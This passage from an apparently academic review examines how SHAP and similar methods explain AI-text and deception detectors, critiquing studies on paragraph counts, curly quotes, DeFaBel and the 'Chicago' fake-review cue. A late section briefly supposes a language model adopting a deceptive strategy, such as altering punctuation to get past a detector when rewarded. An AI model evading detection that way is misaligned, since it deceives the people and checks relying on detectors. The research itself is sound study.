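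That doesn't follow. A feature's SHAP ranking depends on how much it varies and on which other features share the credit, and retraining with another random seed can be enough to change it. The direct check is to compare the classes in each dataset. Pudasaini and colleagues publish the averages, though they don't use them for this purpose:

| Feature | PAN CLEF, human / AI | COLING, human / AI | Ghostbuster, human / AI |
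|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paragraphs | 26.4 / 17.9 | 7.1 / 3.8 | 12.6 / 9.1 |
| Compression ratio | 0.489 / 0.482 | 0.591 / 0.542 | 0.485 / 0.463 |
| Part-of-speech diversity | 2.32 / 2.19 | 11.99 / 11.97 | 13.09 / 12.67 |
| Share of pronouns | 0.124 / 0.084 | 0.074 / 0.071 | 0.085 / 0.066 |
| Different words ÷ all words | 0.555 / 0.590 | 0.626 / 0.608 | 0.494 / 0.494 |
| Share of modal verbs | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.012 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.011 |

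All three top-ranked features are higher in human texts in every dataset, although the rankings changed. Of the 30 features, 19 differ in the same direction in all three datasets, and the other 11 reverse or show no difference in at least one. This is only slightly better evidence of generality than the SHAP plots provide, because human texts are longer in all three datasets and ten of the 19 features are counts that grow with length. The paper also gives no measure of spread, so the smaller differences could be chance.

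Another problem is that some averages for part-of-speech diversity are too high for the paper's definition of the feature, the entropy of a text's part-of-speech tags. With the 50 or so tags in common use, this entropy can't exceed about 5.6 bits. The PAN CLEF averages are below that limit, but the other two datasets have averages of 12 and 13, so the researchers probably calculated the feature differently for them. A decision tree that had learned to split PAN CLEF texts at 2.2 would then put every COLING text on the same side. Unless the researchers rescaled each dataset separately, part of XGBoost's fall could be due to this difference in processing rather than to any trait of machine-written text.

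Pudasaini and colleagues examined the random forest's errors on COLING. The AI texts it labelled correctly had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it mistook for AI. The human texts it labelled correctly had a median of 17. They call the number of paragraphs a formatting artefact. It may well be, since line breaks often depend on how someone copied a text from a web page. But human texts had more paragraphs in all three datasets, so people may really break up their writing more. Joining each text into one paragraph and running the detector again would show how much it relies on the breaks. To find out whether people really do use more paragraphs, researchers would need human and machine texts of the same genre and length, processed in the same way.

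The compression ratio partly measures length, because gzip can hardly shrink a very short text. The human texts that the forest labelled AI were most often 34 words long, and the AI texts that it missed were most often 14 words long. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend a minimum length for detection, which seems sensible whatever explains the other features.

### Curly quotation marks

SHAP helped more in a study where nobody had chosen the features beforehand. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write up to 1,000 small programs that each measure one property of a text, then trained a random forest on their outputs. Their best detector reached an F1 of 98.8 on Ghostbuster. Each program had a plain-English description, so a list of the top SHAP features was easy to read.

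Two of the top three features were the share of quotation marks that are curly instead of straight and the proportion of characters inside parentheses. Quotation marks in human texts were nearly always all curly or all straight, which Poesia and Sampaio suggest could reflect the settings of the writer's device. AI texts often mixed the two. Almost all texts with more than a tenth of their characters in parentheses were written by humans.

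Few people would have thought to check quotation marks, so this is a real discovery about the dataset, but it is much less clear whether it is also a discovery about AI writing. The language models may have produced the mixture of quotation mark styles, or someone may have introduced it when preparing the files. Even if it came from the models, pasting a text into a program that converts all quotation marks to one style would remove it. The score of 98.8 doesn't show whether the mixture is a trait of AI writing, because the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts.

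For images, the same paper includes a test with changed data. A classifier of land birds and water birds correctly identified every land bird shown against land, but only 84 per cent of those shown against water. In one of the errors, two of the three features with the highest SHAP scores measured vegetation. The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and SHAP helped to identify what. The evidence on quotation marks comes only from SHAP, without a test on changed data.

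### Vocabulary and predictability

Lexical diversity looks more likely than punctuation to be a lasting trait of machine writing. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) examined it in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* while replicating a detector from a 2023 competition. The competition's training texts were legal documents, tweets and Wikipedia articles, while the test texts were news and reviews, so every result comes from genres absent from the training data.

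Skurla and colleagues added 26 measured features to the original system, and lexical diversity was the most useful of the new groups. SHAP showed that higher lexical diversity pushed the output towards "AI" when the task was to separate human from machine texts. When the task was to name the model that had written a text, the same feature separated groups of models. They therefore call lexical diversity "class-dependent rather than universal". Because this compares tasks rather than datasets, it doesn't show that the association with AI writing fails in other datasets. Averages from Pudasaini and colleagues are more direct evidence that it does. The ratio of different words to all words was higher for AI in PAN CLEF, higher for humans in COLING and equal in Ghostbuster, although text length also affects this ratio.

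The improvement from the new features was no larger than the variation between random seeds. A random forest that used only linguistic features scored 0.43 on the English test, where guessing scores about 0.5. SHAP still ranks the features of such a model, and the plot looks the same as one from a model that works.

Predictability held up much better. It measures how probable each successive word is according to a language model, on the theory that machines choose more expected words than people do. A detector based on predictability alone scored 0.89 on the English news and reviews, while a fine-tuned BERT-type model that used the words themselves as input scored 0.56. Shuffling the predictability outputs in the final combined model lowered its score by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.035 for lexical diversity. This is good evidence that predictability is a cue across genres, but weaker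 evidence about today's AI text, because all the machine texts came from six early models of the BLOOM and GPT-3 families.

### Naming the patterns in a SHAP plot

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) name three patterns that they saw in a few plots, and the names can make the patterns sound like established findings. Their main detector was a RoBERTa model that they fine-tuned on a varied collection of human and AI texts. They tested it on 1,199 news articles by people and 3,597 by three language models, all cut to about 150 words. It mislabelled only one of the human articles, but it mislabelled 339 of 2,000 human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles (16.95 per cent).

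Morloher and colleagues warn that they changed the subject matter and the generating model at the same time, so they can't tell which affected the results. The warning is fair for the detector's overall accuracy, but it doesn't apply to the 16.95 per cent figure, which is calculated from human texts alone. The detector did mislabel far more of the Wikipedia introductions, and the researchers used SHAP scores to look for the reason.

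**"Call-to-Action" syndrome.** Across 50 correctly detected AI articles, "If", "interested" and "questions" had some of the highest scores towards "AI". Morloher and colleagues attribute this to the helpful manner of chatbots, which tend to end with an invitation to get in touch. But they had told the models to write as a reporter for "a hyper-local neighborhood app", while the human articles came from national news. One would expect articles in a neighbourhood app to invite readers to get in touch, whoever writes them. They mention the mismatch as a possible confound. Regenerating the articles with a prompt for national news would show whether the invitations remain.

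**"Specificity Bias".** In AI articles that the detector misclassified as human, names such as "Mesa County Courthouse" and "Judge Rosemary Barkett" pushed the output towards "human". The proposed explanation is that invented names make a text look like real reporting, but the evidence comes from a handful of articles. A proper test would replace the names with phrases like "a local courthouse" in several hundred AI articles and record how the output changes.

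The third name, the **"Wikipedia Paradox"**, stands for the idea that formal human prose varies so little in its predictability that it looks machine-made. In the main example, "John", "original" and "an" each scored +0.0149 towards "AI". Morloher and colleagues say that this supports a link with formality and factual density. But they used Partition SHAP, so the identical scores may be equal shares of one group's score from a calculation that stopped early. If so, the scores don't measure the effect of "John" in particular.

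The second and third names are also hard to reconcile. A person's name counts as human-looking specific detail in one explanation and as AI-like factual density in the other. Both could be true in different contexts, but then "specificity" doesn't predict how another name would affect the detector's output.

Morloher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure predictability or its variation, or combine the SHAP scores of all 339 mislabelled introductions. Comparing those 339 with the 1,661 that the detector got right would be the obvious first test of the paradox, and it doesn't require SHAP. Until someone does it, the names are hypotheses. The paper's conclusion about the limits of detectors in formal writing rests on the error rate, which is solid for this detector and dataset, and on an untested explanation.

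Their results also show that a detector can score badly on a new dataset because its threshold is wrong, even when what it learned carries over. The detector caught only 48 per cent of the AI news articles at the usual threshold of 0.5, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.995, so it almost always gave an AI article a higher score than a human one. Pudasaini and colleagues report only F1 scores for their transfers between PAN CLEF and COLING, so some of their drops in F1 could also come from a poorly placed threshold.

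### Political words in Portuguese fake news

The clearest reversal of word scores between datasets comes from research on fake-news detection. Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, trained a Portuguese version of BERT on two Brazilian news collections: Fake.Br (2016 to 2018) and FakeRecogna (2019 to 2021). They explained the classifiers' decisions with LIME and integrated gradients instead of SHAP.

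Words about politicians mostly pushed the FakeRecogna classifiers' output towards "real", while the political words that LIME highlighted pushed the Fake.Br classifiers' output towards "fake". Vicentini and colleagues suggest that the change of government between the two datasets' periods may be responsible. Someone who had seen the explanations for only one dataset might have concluded that political words are a general sign of fake news, or of real news, depending on the dataset.

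They read only 32 explanations closely, so this observation would not be strong evidence on its own, but word counts in the datasets support it. Proper nouns were more common in real news in FakeRecogna but more common in fake news in Fake.Br, so the association reversed in the data itself and not only in the models' use of it.

Every classifier's accuracy fell by at least 16 per cent on the other collection, and in the worst case it fell from 96 to 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The explanations were not recomputed on the outside articles, so the experiment shows that the classifiers failed to transfer, but not that political words caused the errors.

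The highest-scoring words may not have been the main cause of the classifiers' decisions. When Vicentini and colleagues removed the top five from the sampled articles, most classifiers' confidence barely changed. One classifier's average confidence fell from 0.968 to 0.960. Only one classifier, explained with LIME, changed sharply, from 0.97 with three words removed to 0.50 with four. The others presumably relied on many words, or on features such as length, which highlighting words would not reveal. Fake articles averaged 92 words and real ones 120.

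### Using word scores together with outside data

Word scores can reveal patterns that simple counts miss. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) took 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, scored their tokens with the L2 gradient, and grouped the reviews by their five highest-scoring tokens. One of the five groups consisted almost entirely of reviews with a numerical rating such as "3/10". Grouping the reviews by how strongly their words were associated with the predicted label did not find these ratings, because "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. Integrated gradients also did badly, so the result depends on the scoring method.

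Whether the rating is an artifact depends on what the classifier is for. "3/10" would express a low opinion on any film site, so it is an excellent cue for a developer who wants to sort reviews. But it undermines a test of whether a model understands criticism, because the model can get the answer from the rating alone. A model that relies on ratings may also do badly on reviews without them. Ebert and colleagues could see the pattern in the scores, but they needed to know what a rating means to judge whether it was an artifact.

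In the studies of AI text, SHAP identified specific features that might be accidents of the dataset, such as paragraph breaks and curly quotation marks. It could not show which of them would still separate human from machine texts in another collection, because SHAP scores explain a model trained on only one. Testing the detector on outside data shows how much performance drops, but not which feature caused the drop. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret without a detector trained on the new data for comparison.

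The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. For the Ghostbuster detector, a researcher could convert every quotation mark to the straight kind, retrain the detector, and compare the old and new versions on essays from another source. If the new version does better on those essays, the quotation marks were a shortcut. If it does worse, the quotation marks helped identify AI writing in the second collection too, and the researcher could then check whether someone prepared both collections with the same software.

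## When a linguistic cue counts as a strategy of deception

If "my" were more common in fake reviews than in genuine ones in every collection tested, it would be a reliable cue, but not necessarily a strategy. A strategy has to serve a goal, at least in the writer's mind, though it doesn't have to work. A liar who adds family details to sound like a real guest is using a strategy even if no reader believes the review. The liar doesn't have to choose each word deliberately either, as long as the pattern would change if the goal did.

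Other explanations predict the same difference in word counts. The extra "my" could be a by-product of having no real trip to remember. The task could also have caused it, if the researcher asked people to write in a customer's voice and they overdid it. Or the people who wrote each class might use "my" at different rates even when they are all honest.

SHAP can't show which of these explanations is true. The classifier gets the same texts and labels whichever one is true, so the SHAP scores are the same.

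### What theories of deceptive language predict

Psychologists have several theories of why lies should read differently from the truth. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger summarize five of them in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025). The last column of the table shows whether the reason each theory gives fits the definition of a strategy.

| Theory | Why lies should differ | Expected in lies | Strategy? |
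|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Inventing a story takes more effort than telling the truth | Simpler sentences, fewer words like "but" and "except", more motion verbs like "go" | Mostly not |
| Distancing | Liars protect themselves from blame and discomfort | Fewer "I" and "my", more "he", "she" and "they" | Possibly |
| Reality monitoring | Memories of real events contain more sensory detail than imagined ones | Fewer sights, sounds, places and times | No |
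| Verifiability approach | Details that someone can check may expose the lie | Fewer checkable names, places and times | Yes |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars mislead by breaking the norms of conversation | Omissions, vagueness, irrelevant material | Yes |

Four of the five theories predict that liars give less detail or say less. If a classifier gives "few place names" a high score towards "deceptive", the writer may have left the places out on purpose or may have had no memory of any. The cue is the same in both cases, so even measuring it perfectly would not favour one theory over the other.

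Distancing is difficult to classify as a strategy because a liar might avoid "I" deliberately or out of discomfort. Liars also don't always use "I" less. Velutharambath and colleagues cite cross-cultural studies in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more. Ott and colleagues found that their paid reviewers used "I" and "my" more, and suggested that they were trying to seem credible. Because researchers can explain either result as a strategy, they need evidence beyond the word count to support that explanation.

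The verifiability approach makes the clearest prediction about strategy, which is that liars give fewer checkable details than truth tellers. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021), in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements*, pooled earlier studies and supported this prediction. The difference was much larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, and smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible. Both results make sense if liars decide how much checkable detail to risk, since an investigator may well check an alibi, while a liar who wants to look credible has a reason to supply details anyway. But a comparison across studies can't show that the incentive caused the smaller difference, because the studies may differ in other ways.

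The same meta-analysis found no clear evidence either way on whether liars compensate for this with details that nobody can check. The Bayes factor was 1.12, and a value of 1 means that the data favour neither side.

### Reading behaviour from SHAP values

In *An Explainable XGBoost-based Approach on Assessing Detection of Deception and Disinformation*, Mbaziira and Sabir (2024) used SHAP to look for patterns of deception in fake news written by internet trolls. They trained four XGBoost models, each on a mixture of disinformation and one other source: Facebook scams, emails from the Enron fraud case, favourable fake reviews or unfavourable ones. The models used 17 measured features. For each feature, the paper lists the pattern expected in deceptive writing, such as fewer "I"s, lower lexical diversity or more punctuation.

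They then interpreted the SHAP plots in these terms, making two claims about strategy for the model trained with scams. They described low use of "I" as "consistent with deception pattern for avoiding accountability". They also reported fewer analytical words, which they explained as a way to keep messages simple enough to reuse in other campaigns.

Elsewhere in the paper, Mbaziira and Sabir instead explain cues by the type of text and the people who wrote it. They attribute the small number of sentences and limited punctuation in the Enron model to the style of business email, and they take the use of long words as a sign that educated people ran the fraud. Nothing in the plots shows why such explanations should apply to punctuation but not to "I". Mbaziira and Sabir do report one pattern, in nouns and verbs, that contradicts their expectations.

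The evidence supports only a small part of the argument from a score to a strategy. Each model was trained on 200 texts and tested on only 20, so accuracies of 75 to 85 per cent mean 15 to 17 correct answers. For 15 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 89 per cent. The test texts were disinformation, as was half of the training data, so the test is not evidence that the patterns hold for other kinds of deception. Low use of "I" across the plotted texts doesn't show that the deceptive ones use it less than the truthful ones. Even if they did, genre could explain the difference, because news writing tends to avoid "I" whether or not it is true.

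In *Explainable BERT Embeddings for Veracity Assessment in Criminal Investigations*, Haq, Fatichah and Yuniarti (2026) want to direct investigators to the parts of a statement that need checking. They transcribed 320 videos from a Miami University database rather than using criminal statements. In the videos, students and other people connected with the university, aged 18 to 26, tell the truth or lie. In the printed examples, a speaker describes people she knows. A neural network predicts a "truth" score between 0 and 1 for each transcript, and SHAP then scores the words. The paper presents "something" and "our" as potential indicators of deceptive or truthful language.

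The best version of the model explained 31 per cent of the variation in the scores of the test transcripts. (The 39 per cent in the abstract is for the training data.) It is also unclear what the scores measure. Haq and colleagues describe them as the share of a speaker's statements that were true. Yet one of their examples, whose code seems to mark it as a negative lie, scores 0.60, while two apparently truthful clips score only 0.77. The score may instead be the share of viewers who believed the speaker. If so, the high-scoring words are ones that sound honest or dishonest to an audience, whether or not liars use them.

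The data would allow a better test, since the examples include two truthful descriptions and two false ones from the same speaker. Comparing how often each person uses "our" in true and false statements would show whether the word is associated with lying, after accounting for differences between speakers. It would not show whether anyone chose the word for effect.

### Deception defined by belief

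Velutharambath and colleagues designed a dataset that removes some of these rival explanations. They count a text as deceptive if its writer argues for something they do not believe, whether or not it is true. Someone who believes that camels store water in their humps is honest but wrong when arguing for that belief, and deceptive when arguing, correctly, that the humps contain fat.

They collected three sets of arguments, which they call DeFaBel:

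- The first German corpus has 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive. Participants wrote a persuasive argument for a statement the researchers gave them and afterwards reported whether they believed it.
- The second German corpus has 968 texts, half of them deceptive. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so participants now committed themselves beforehand. They picked the statement they believed most strongly from five pairs of opposites, confirmed their choice and gave reasons for it. Each then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order.
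- The English corpus has 804 texts, half of them deceptive, and uses the same procedure with participants in the United Kingdom.

In the second and third corpora, each person wrote an honest text and a deceptive one on the same topic. Both texts were meant to persuade a reader who strongly believed the opposite. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum. Differences between people therefore can't explain a cue in these corpora, and the instructions for the two texts differed only slightly.

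They measured dozens of cues from the theories and correlated each with the label. No correlation was statistically significant in any of the three corpora, and none was stronger than 0.09 in either direction, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

For comparison, they ran the same analysis on four older English datasets. The cross-cultural dataset and DecOp contain true and false opinions on subjects such as abortion. Open Domain contains single sentences on any topic, and Intention contains true and false accounts of plans for the coming week. In the table, a positive number means the cue is more common in truthful texts, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

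| Cue | DeFaBel, English | Cross-cultural | DecOp | Open Domain | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to oneself | −0.03 | 0.17* | 0.15* | −0.04 | 0.09* |
| Number of words | −0.09 | 0.22* | 0.25* | −0.02 | 0.11* |
| Words like "but" and "except" | −0.02 | 0.11* | 0.10* | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Named people | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.08* | 0.02 | 0.13* |
| LIWC's "cognition" words | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07* | −0.09* | 0.14* |

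Liars referred to themselves less in three of the four older datasets, as the distancing theory predicts. But mentions of named people were significantly more common in lies in DecOp and in truthful texts in Intention, and the effect for "cognition" words also changed direction between datasets. The results for the two opinion datasets match most closely, perhaps because the researchers collected them in similar ways.

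The asterisks make the contrast with DeFaBel look larger than it is. After correction for testing about 60 cues, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.12 to be significant with 804 texts, but only 0.04 with the 7,168 texts of Open Domain. The size of the correlations is therefore a better guide than their significance. Judged by size, the cues in DeFaBel and Open Domain are both very weak, while those in DecOp are noticeably stronger. The analysis also doesn't account for each person having written two texts. Comparing each writer's honest text with their deceptive one might reveal small differences that it misses.

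The classifiers had similar difficulties. Velutharambath and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the measured cues and fine-tuned a BERT-type model on the texts, then tested them on topics not in the training data. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two classes. Random guessing gets about 0.5.

| Dataset | Best model using measured cues | Fine-tuned BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|
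| DeFaBel, first German corpus | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DeFaBel, second German corpus | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeFaBel, English | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cross-cultural | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DecOp | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Open Domain | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Intention | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The DeFaBel test sets contain only 150 to 203 texts, so a small real advantage over guessing could go unnoticed. With 150 texts, the margin of error on an accuracy of 50 per cent is about 8 percentage points. But an advantage as large as the one on DecOp would have been obvious.

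Prompting large language models to judge the texts did not help much. With a simple prompt, they labelled most DeFaBel texts truthful. In one set of four examples, two writers argued that camel humps hold water and two that they hold fat, and one writer on each side was being deceptive. Mistral-7B labelled all four truthful, mostly on the grounds that the information was accurate. That reason is plausible but has nothing to do with what the writers believed.

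### How weak cues can give 74 per cent accuracy

A much larger review, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It pooled 3,653 models from 97 datasets and found an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Single cues do much worse. In a 2015 meta-analysis of cues that programs like LIWC can count, Hauch and colleagues found a small difference between lies and truthful statements. Loconte and colleagues convert this difference to an accuracy of 55.2 per cent. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, report that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue to lying that people can detect.

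The conversion starts from Hedges' g, the difference between the averages of two groups measured in standard deviations. If lies and truths are equally common and the cue follows a bell curve in each group, a cutoff halfway between the two averages gives

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value from 2015 is g = 0.26, and Φ(0.13) = 0.552. For checkable details, g is 0.49 in one meta-analysis, which gives 59.7 per cent.

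A classifier can be right about three times out of four without any single word being a good sign of lying, because weak cues can add up. If k independent cues each show a difference of g, combining them gives a difference of g√k. An accuracy of 74.4 per cent corresponds to a combined difference of 1.31, so it would take about 25 independent cues with g = 0.26. Real cues overlap, because a longer text contains more of almost everything, so more than 25 would be needed.

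The classifier could also use self-references in one dataset and named people in another, and reach 74 per cent in both. The full review covers 6,136 models, and researchers tested only 24 per cent of them on independent data. The average is thus mostly evidence that lies and truthful statements differ within a dataset. It is compatible with the finding by Velutharambath and colleagues that the differences change between datasets and nearly disappear when the writer, topic and purpose stay the same.

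Some of the 74 per cent accuracy probably comes from how researchers collected the texts. About a quarter of the reports used the hotel reviews by paid writers and TripAdvisor members, and Loconte and colleagues warn that the different origins of the two classes may inflate accuracy. Only 12 per cent of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Predicted accuracy was 5.7 points higher for experiments in which researchers told people to lie but could not verify each statement. They suggest that such instructions may separate truth from deception more cleanly. Traces of the instructions in the texts would also raise accuracy.

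These adjusted figures are rough. The same statistical analysis predicts 12.8 per cent accuracy for data whose labels rest on weak inference, which is far below what guessing would achieve, and the paper advises caution about that number.

Testing a model on a different dataset lowered predicted accuracy by only 4.7 points on average, which suggests that at least some cues carry over between similar tasks. If every cue were an accident of how one dataset was collected, accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent. However, some of the "different" datasets may closely resemble the training data, and Loconte and colleagues cite cases in which a model trained on false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions.

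### Arguments and accounts of events

DeFaBel is a poor test of some of the theories. Reality monitoring concerns how remembered events differ from invented ones, but an argument about camels' humps need not describe any event. According to the verifiability approach, liars avoid details that could expose them, but the facts about camels are equally easy to check whatever the writer believes. Finding almost no cues in these arguments therefore shows little about false alibis or invented hotel stays.

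The stakes were also low, since nobody suffered any consequences for arguing against their beliefs and everyone received the bonus in the end. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to lies with serious consequences. They suggest that the task itself hides the cues, because liars and honest debaters can use the same tools of persuasion in an argument. Someone who argues the other side on request may not even be lying in the ordinary sense. The text is deceptive under the belief-based definition, but the participant may have treated it as a debating exercise.

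The texts in the Intention dataset are closer to accounts of events than DeFaBel's, and their cues are stronger, which gives the objection some support. But some Intention participants were assigned to tell the truth and others to lie, so the two datasets differ in design as well as genre. Asking the same people for true and false accounts of real events, with the same purpose each time, would separate the effects of design and genre.

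DeFaBel also shows a weakness in using classifiers to look for strategies. All its writers were trying to persuade. If honest and deceptive writers both use confident language for that purpose, it is a strategy in both classes but doesn't separate them, so its SHAP score will be close to zero. The most successful liars may be those who write just as they would when telling the truth. A difference between the classes is therefore neither sufficient evidence of a strategy nor necessary for one.

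### Labelling persuasion directly

Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling the tactics a text uses rather than whether it is honest. *Lumen* (2021) does this for about 3,000 texts, including phishing messages, disinformation, partisan news and mainstream news. The labels mark influence cues such as appeals to authority or scarcity, emotional language, blame, emphasis, and framing an outcome as a gain or a loss. A model then learns to predict which of these cues a text contains.

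If an email threatens to close the reader's account within 24 hours, a phishing classifier might give "24" and "hours" high scores, but a researcher would have to guess why. In a dataset of influence cues, a person has already labelled the passage as pressure through scarcity. If the word scores for that label are high for "within 24 hours", they help show which words express the tactic. Researchers can also compare how often the tactic occurs in phishing and in ordinary messages, so they can still identify it when honest writers use it too.

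The labels still come from readers, who judge what a passage seems designed to do. A bank that really will close an account tomorrow may write the same sentence because it is true. The labels are good evidence that a text contains a recognized means of persuasion, weaker evidence that the writer chose it for that purpose, and no evidence that the message is a lie.

### Evidence of a writer's purpose

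To show that a pattern is a strategy, researchers have to change the writer's purpose and see whether the pattern changes too. Suppose fake reviewers use "my" more often than honest ones, and there are four possible explanations. For each explanation, the table gives the expected result of changing one thing at a time if that explanation alone is true.

| Change to the experiment | Strategy | By-product of having nothing to remember | Trace of the instructions | Different writers |
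|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people write both kinds of review | Difference stays | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| The fake reviewers have stayed at the hotel | Stays | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| The instructions have new wording but the same goal | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Writers learn that readers distrust family stories | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays |

In practice, several explanations may each be partly true, so researchers should expect differences to shrink rather than vanish.

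The last change is the most direct test of strategy, but writers may avoid family stories simply because they take the information as a hint to do so. To separate these explanations, the researchers could give everyone the same information and pay only half of the writers for being believed. If "my" falls much further in the paid group, the writers are probably adjusting it to seem credible, but if it falls equally in both groups, they may just be following what sounded like an instruction.

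In DeFaBel's second and third corpora, the same people wrote both honest and deceptive arguments. These corpora don't test the effect of incentives, because the bonus and the public forum applied to both kinds of argument. The second German corpus added the forum, but it also changed how participants chose their topics and reported their beliefs, so comparing it with the first does not isolate the effect of higher stakes.

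Researchers can also ask participants who have just written a fake review, before telling them what the study is about, to mark the passages they included to sound credible and explain each choice. Someone who writes "I mentioned our anniversary so it would sound like a real trip" provides evidence that no classifier can. But people also invent reasons afterwards, and few would notice how often they had used "my", so their accounts are more useful for tactics such as inventing a family than for pronoun rates. An account is most convincing when experimental results support it, for instance if the writers who mention credibility are also the ones who drop the family stories once those stories no longer benefit them.

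### When the writer is a language model

These experiments are easy to run on a language model because researchers can give it the same facts thousands of times and vary only whether it should inform, persuade or mislead. But researchers usually state the goal in an instruction, which makes it harder to distinguish a strategy from an effect of the instruction's wording. Wording each goal in many different ways would help.

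A definition based on belief is also harder to apply. A researcher can treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as a stand-in for its belief, but this is an assumption. Asking the model why it chose a phrase produces more generated text, which may be plausible but not accurately describe how it chose the phrase. Training can also produce patterns that serve no goal in the task. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which models drifted towards scientifically accurate statements even when prompted to argue the opposite.

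As far as anyone knows, most of the traits that AI-text detectors use are not strategies of deception. Mixing curly and straight quotation marks, for example, doesn't show that a model is trying to pass as human. If the model changed its punctuation only when a prompt offered a reward for getting past a detector, that would be evidence of a strategy. Such rewriting can also get a text past a deception detector without making its false statements any truer.

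## Why "Chicago" marks fake hotel reviews

The word "chicago" was the strongest sign of a fake review in the best classifier that Ott and colleagues trained in 2011. They discussed other highly ranked words, such as "husband" and "vacation". Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, later used "chicago" as their example of a pattern that a model can find but people struggle to understand. Every hotel in the data is in Chicago, so it is odd that the city's name separates fake reviews from genuine ones. Because several teams have studied these reviews, "chicago" is a good example for examining how a word's score might reflect a linguistic strategy.

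### The reviews and the word's weight

The full collection has 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels. The 2011 reviews are all favourable. Ott, Cardie and Hancock added unfavourable ones in 2013 in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, and Mechanical Turk workers again wrote the 400 fakes. The 400 genuine ones came from Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline, TripAdvisor and Yelp, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021).

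Lai and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on single words, which classified 86.3 per cent of held-out reviews correctly, and a BERT model, which classified 90.9 per cent correctly. "Chicago" had a high weight towards "fake" in the linear model. This weight shows that the linear model relies on the word, because deleting it changes the model's output by a known amount, but it isn't evidence that BERT relies on the word too.

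A word's weight in a linear model doesn't prove that the word is associated with fake reviews, because the model can give weight to a word that is equally common in fake and genuine ones. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained ten logistic regressions, each on a different nine tenths of the reviews, and "Chicago" was among the 25 strongest predictors of a fake review in all ten. This shows that the weight is stable, but the ten results aren't independent confirmations, because any two training sets share eight ninths of their reviews. The word also passed a significance test, but that test was of its weight in a model that includes all the other words. "Chicago" is unlikely to be a suppressor, a word that gets weight without itself being associated with either class, and counting the fake and genuine reviews that contain it would show whether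 it is.

### Four explanations

Ott and colleagues print one review of each kind, both about the same hotel. The genuine one calls it "The James". The fake one mentions "the James Chicago Hotel", then promises that the writer will be back to Chicago and back to "the James Chicago". At least four explanations fit this difference:

- **Brand emphasis.** Qu and colleagues suggest that fake reviews promote a hotel by giving its full name, which often includes the city. This would be a strategy, because the name serves the writer's goal. "Hilton" and "millennium", which also appear in hotel names, are signs of a fake too.
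- **Missing local detail.** Lai and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a stay name the city because they have no specific places to name. "Chicago" would then be a by-product. In line with this, "street", "river" and "Michigan" (presumably the avenue) are signs of a genuine review.
- **The writing task.** Each worker saw the hotel's name and website, along with a warning that a review of the wrong hotel would be rejected. Copying out the full name was a safe way to get the dollar.
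- **Different writers.** The genuine TripAdvisor reviewers had all posted before, and their reviews appear on a page that already names the hotel. People used to writing such reviews may not bother to repeat the name.

Two checks on the existing reviews would narrow this down. The first is to count "Chicago" in hotel names separately from "Chicago" on its own. Brand emphasis and the writing task would mainly add it in hotel names, while missing detail would add it on its own. The printed examples include both uses. "Chicago" appears on its own in the fake review that Lai and colleagues use, which begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" The second check is to compare favourable and unfavourable fakes. Someone criticising a hotel has little reason to promote its brand, so if "Chicago" is just as common in unfavourable fakes, promotion is probably not the explanation.

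### Nine patterns behind thirty words

Qu and colleagues tried to get from words to explanations with language models. They kept only the words that were among the strongest predictors in all ten regressions, 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for fakes. They removed very common words first, which probably explains why "my", second on the 2011 list, is missing. They then gave the 30 words to four language models and asked what patterns of language might lie behind them. Combining the answers produced nine patterns, which between them cover 29 of the words:

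| Sign of | Words | Conjectured pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | location, street, river, Michigan | Concrete places and local landmarks |
| Genuine | rate, priceline | Prices, booking sites or value for money |
| Genuine | reviews, helpful, us | Other reviews, or a wish to be useful |
| Genuine | small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | Checkable details of the room |
| Fake | luxury, luxurious | Too much stress on luxury |
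| Fake | hotel, Chicago, millennium | Generic terms and prominent place or brand names |
| Fake | seemed, recently, definitely | Certainty, or vagueness about time |
| Fake | food, towels | Amenities without specifics |
| Fake | husband, vacation, staying, experience | Family roles and staged stories |

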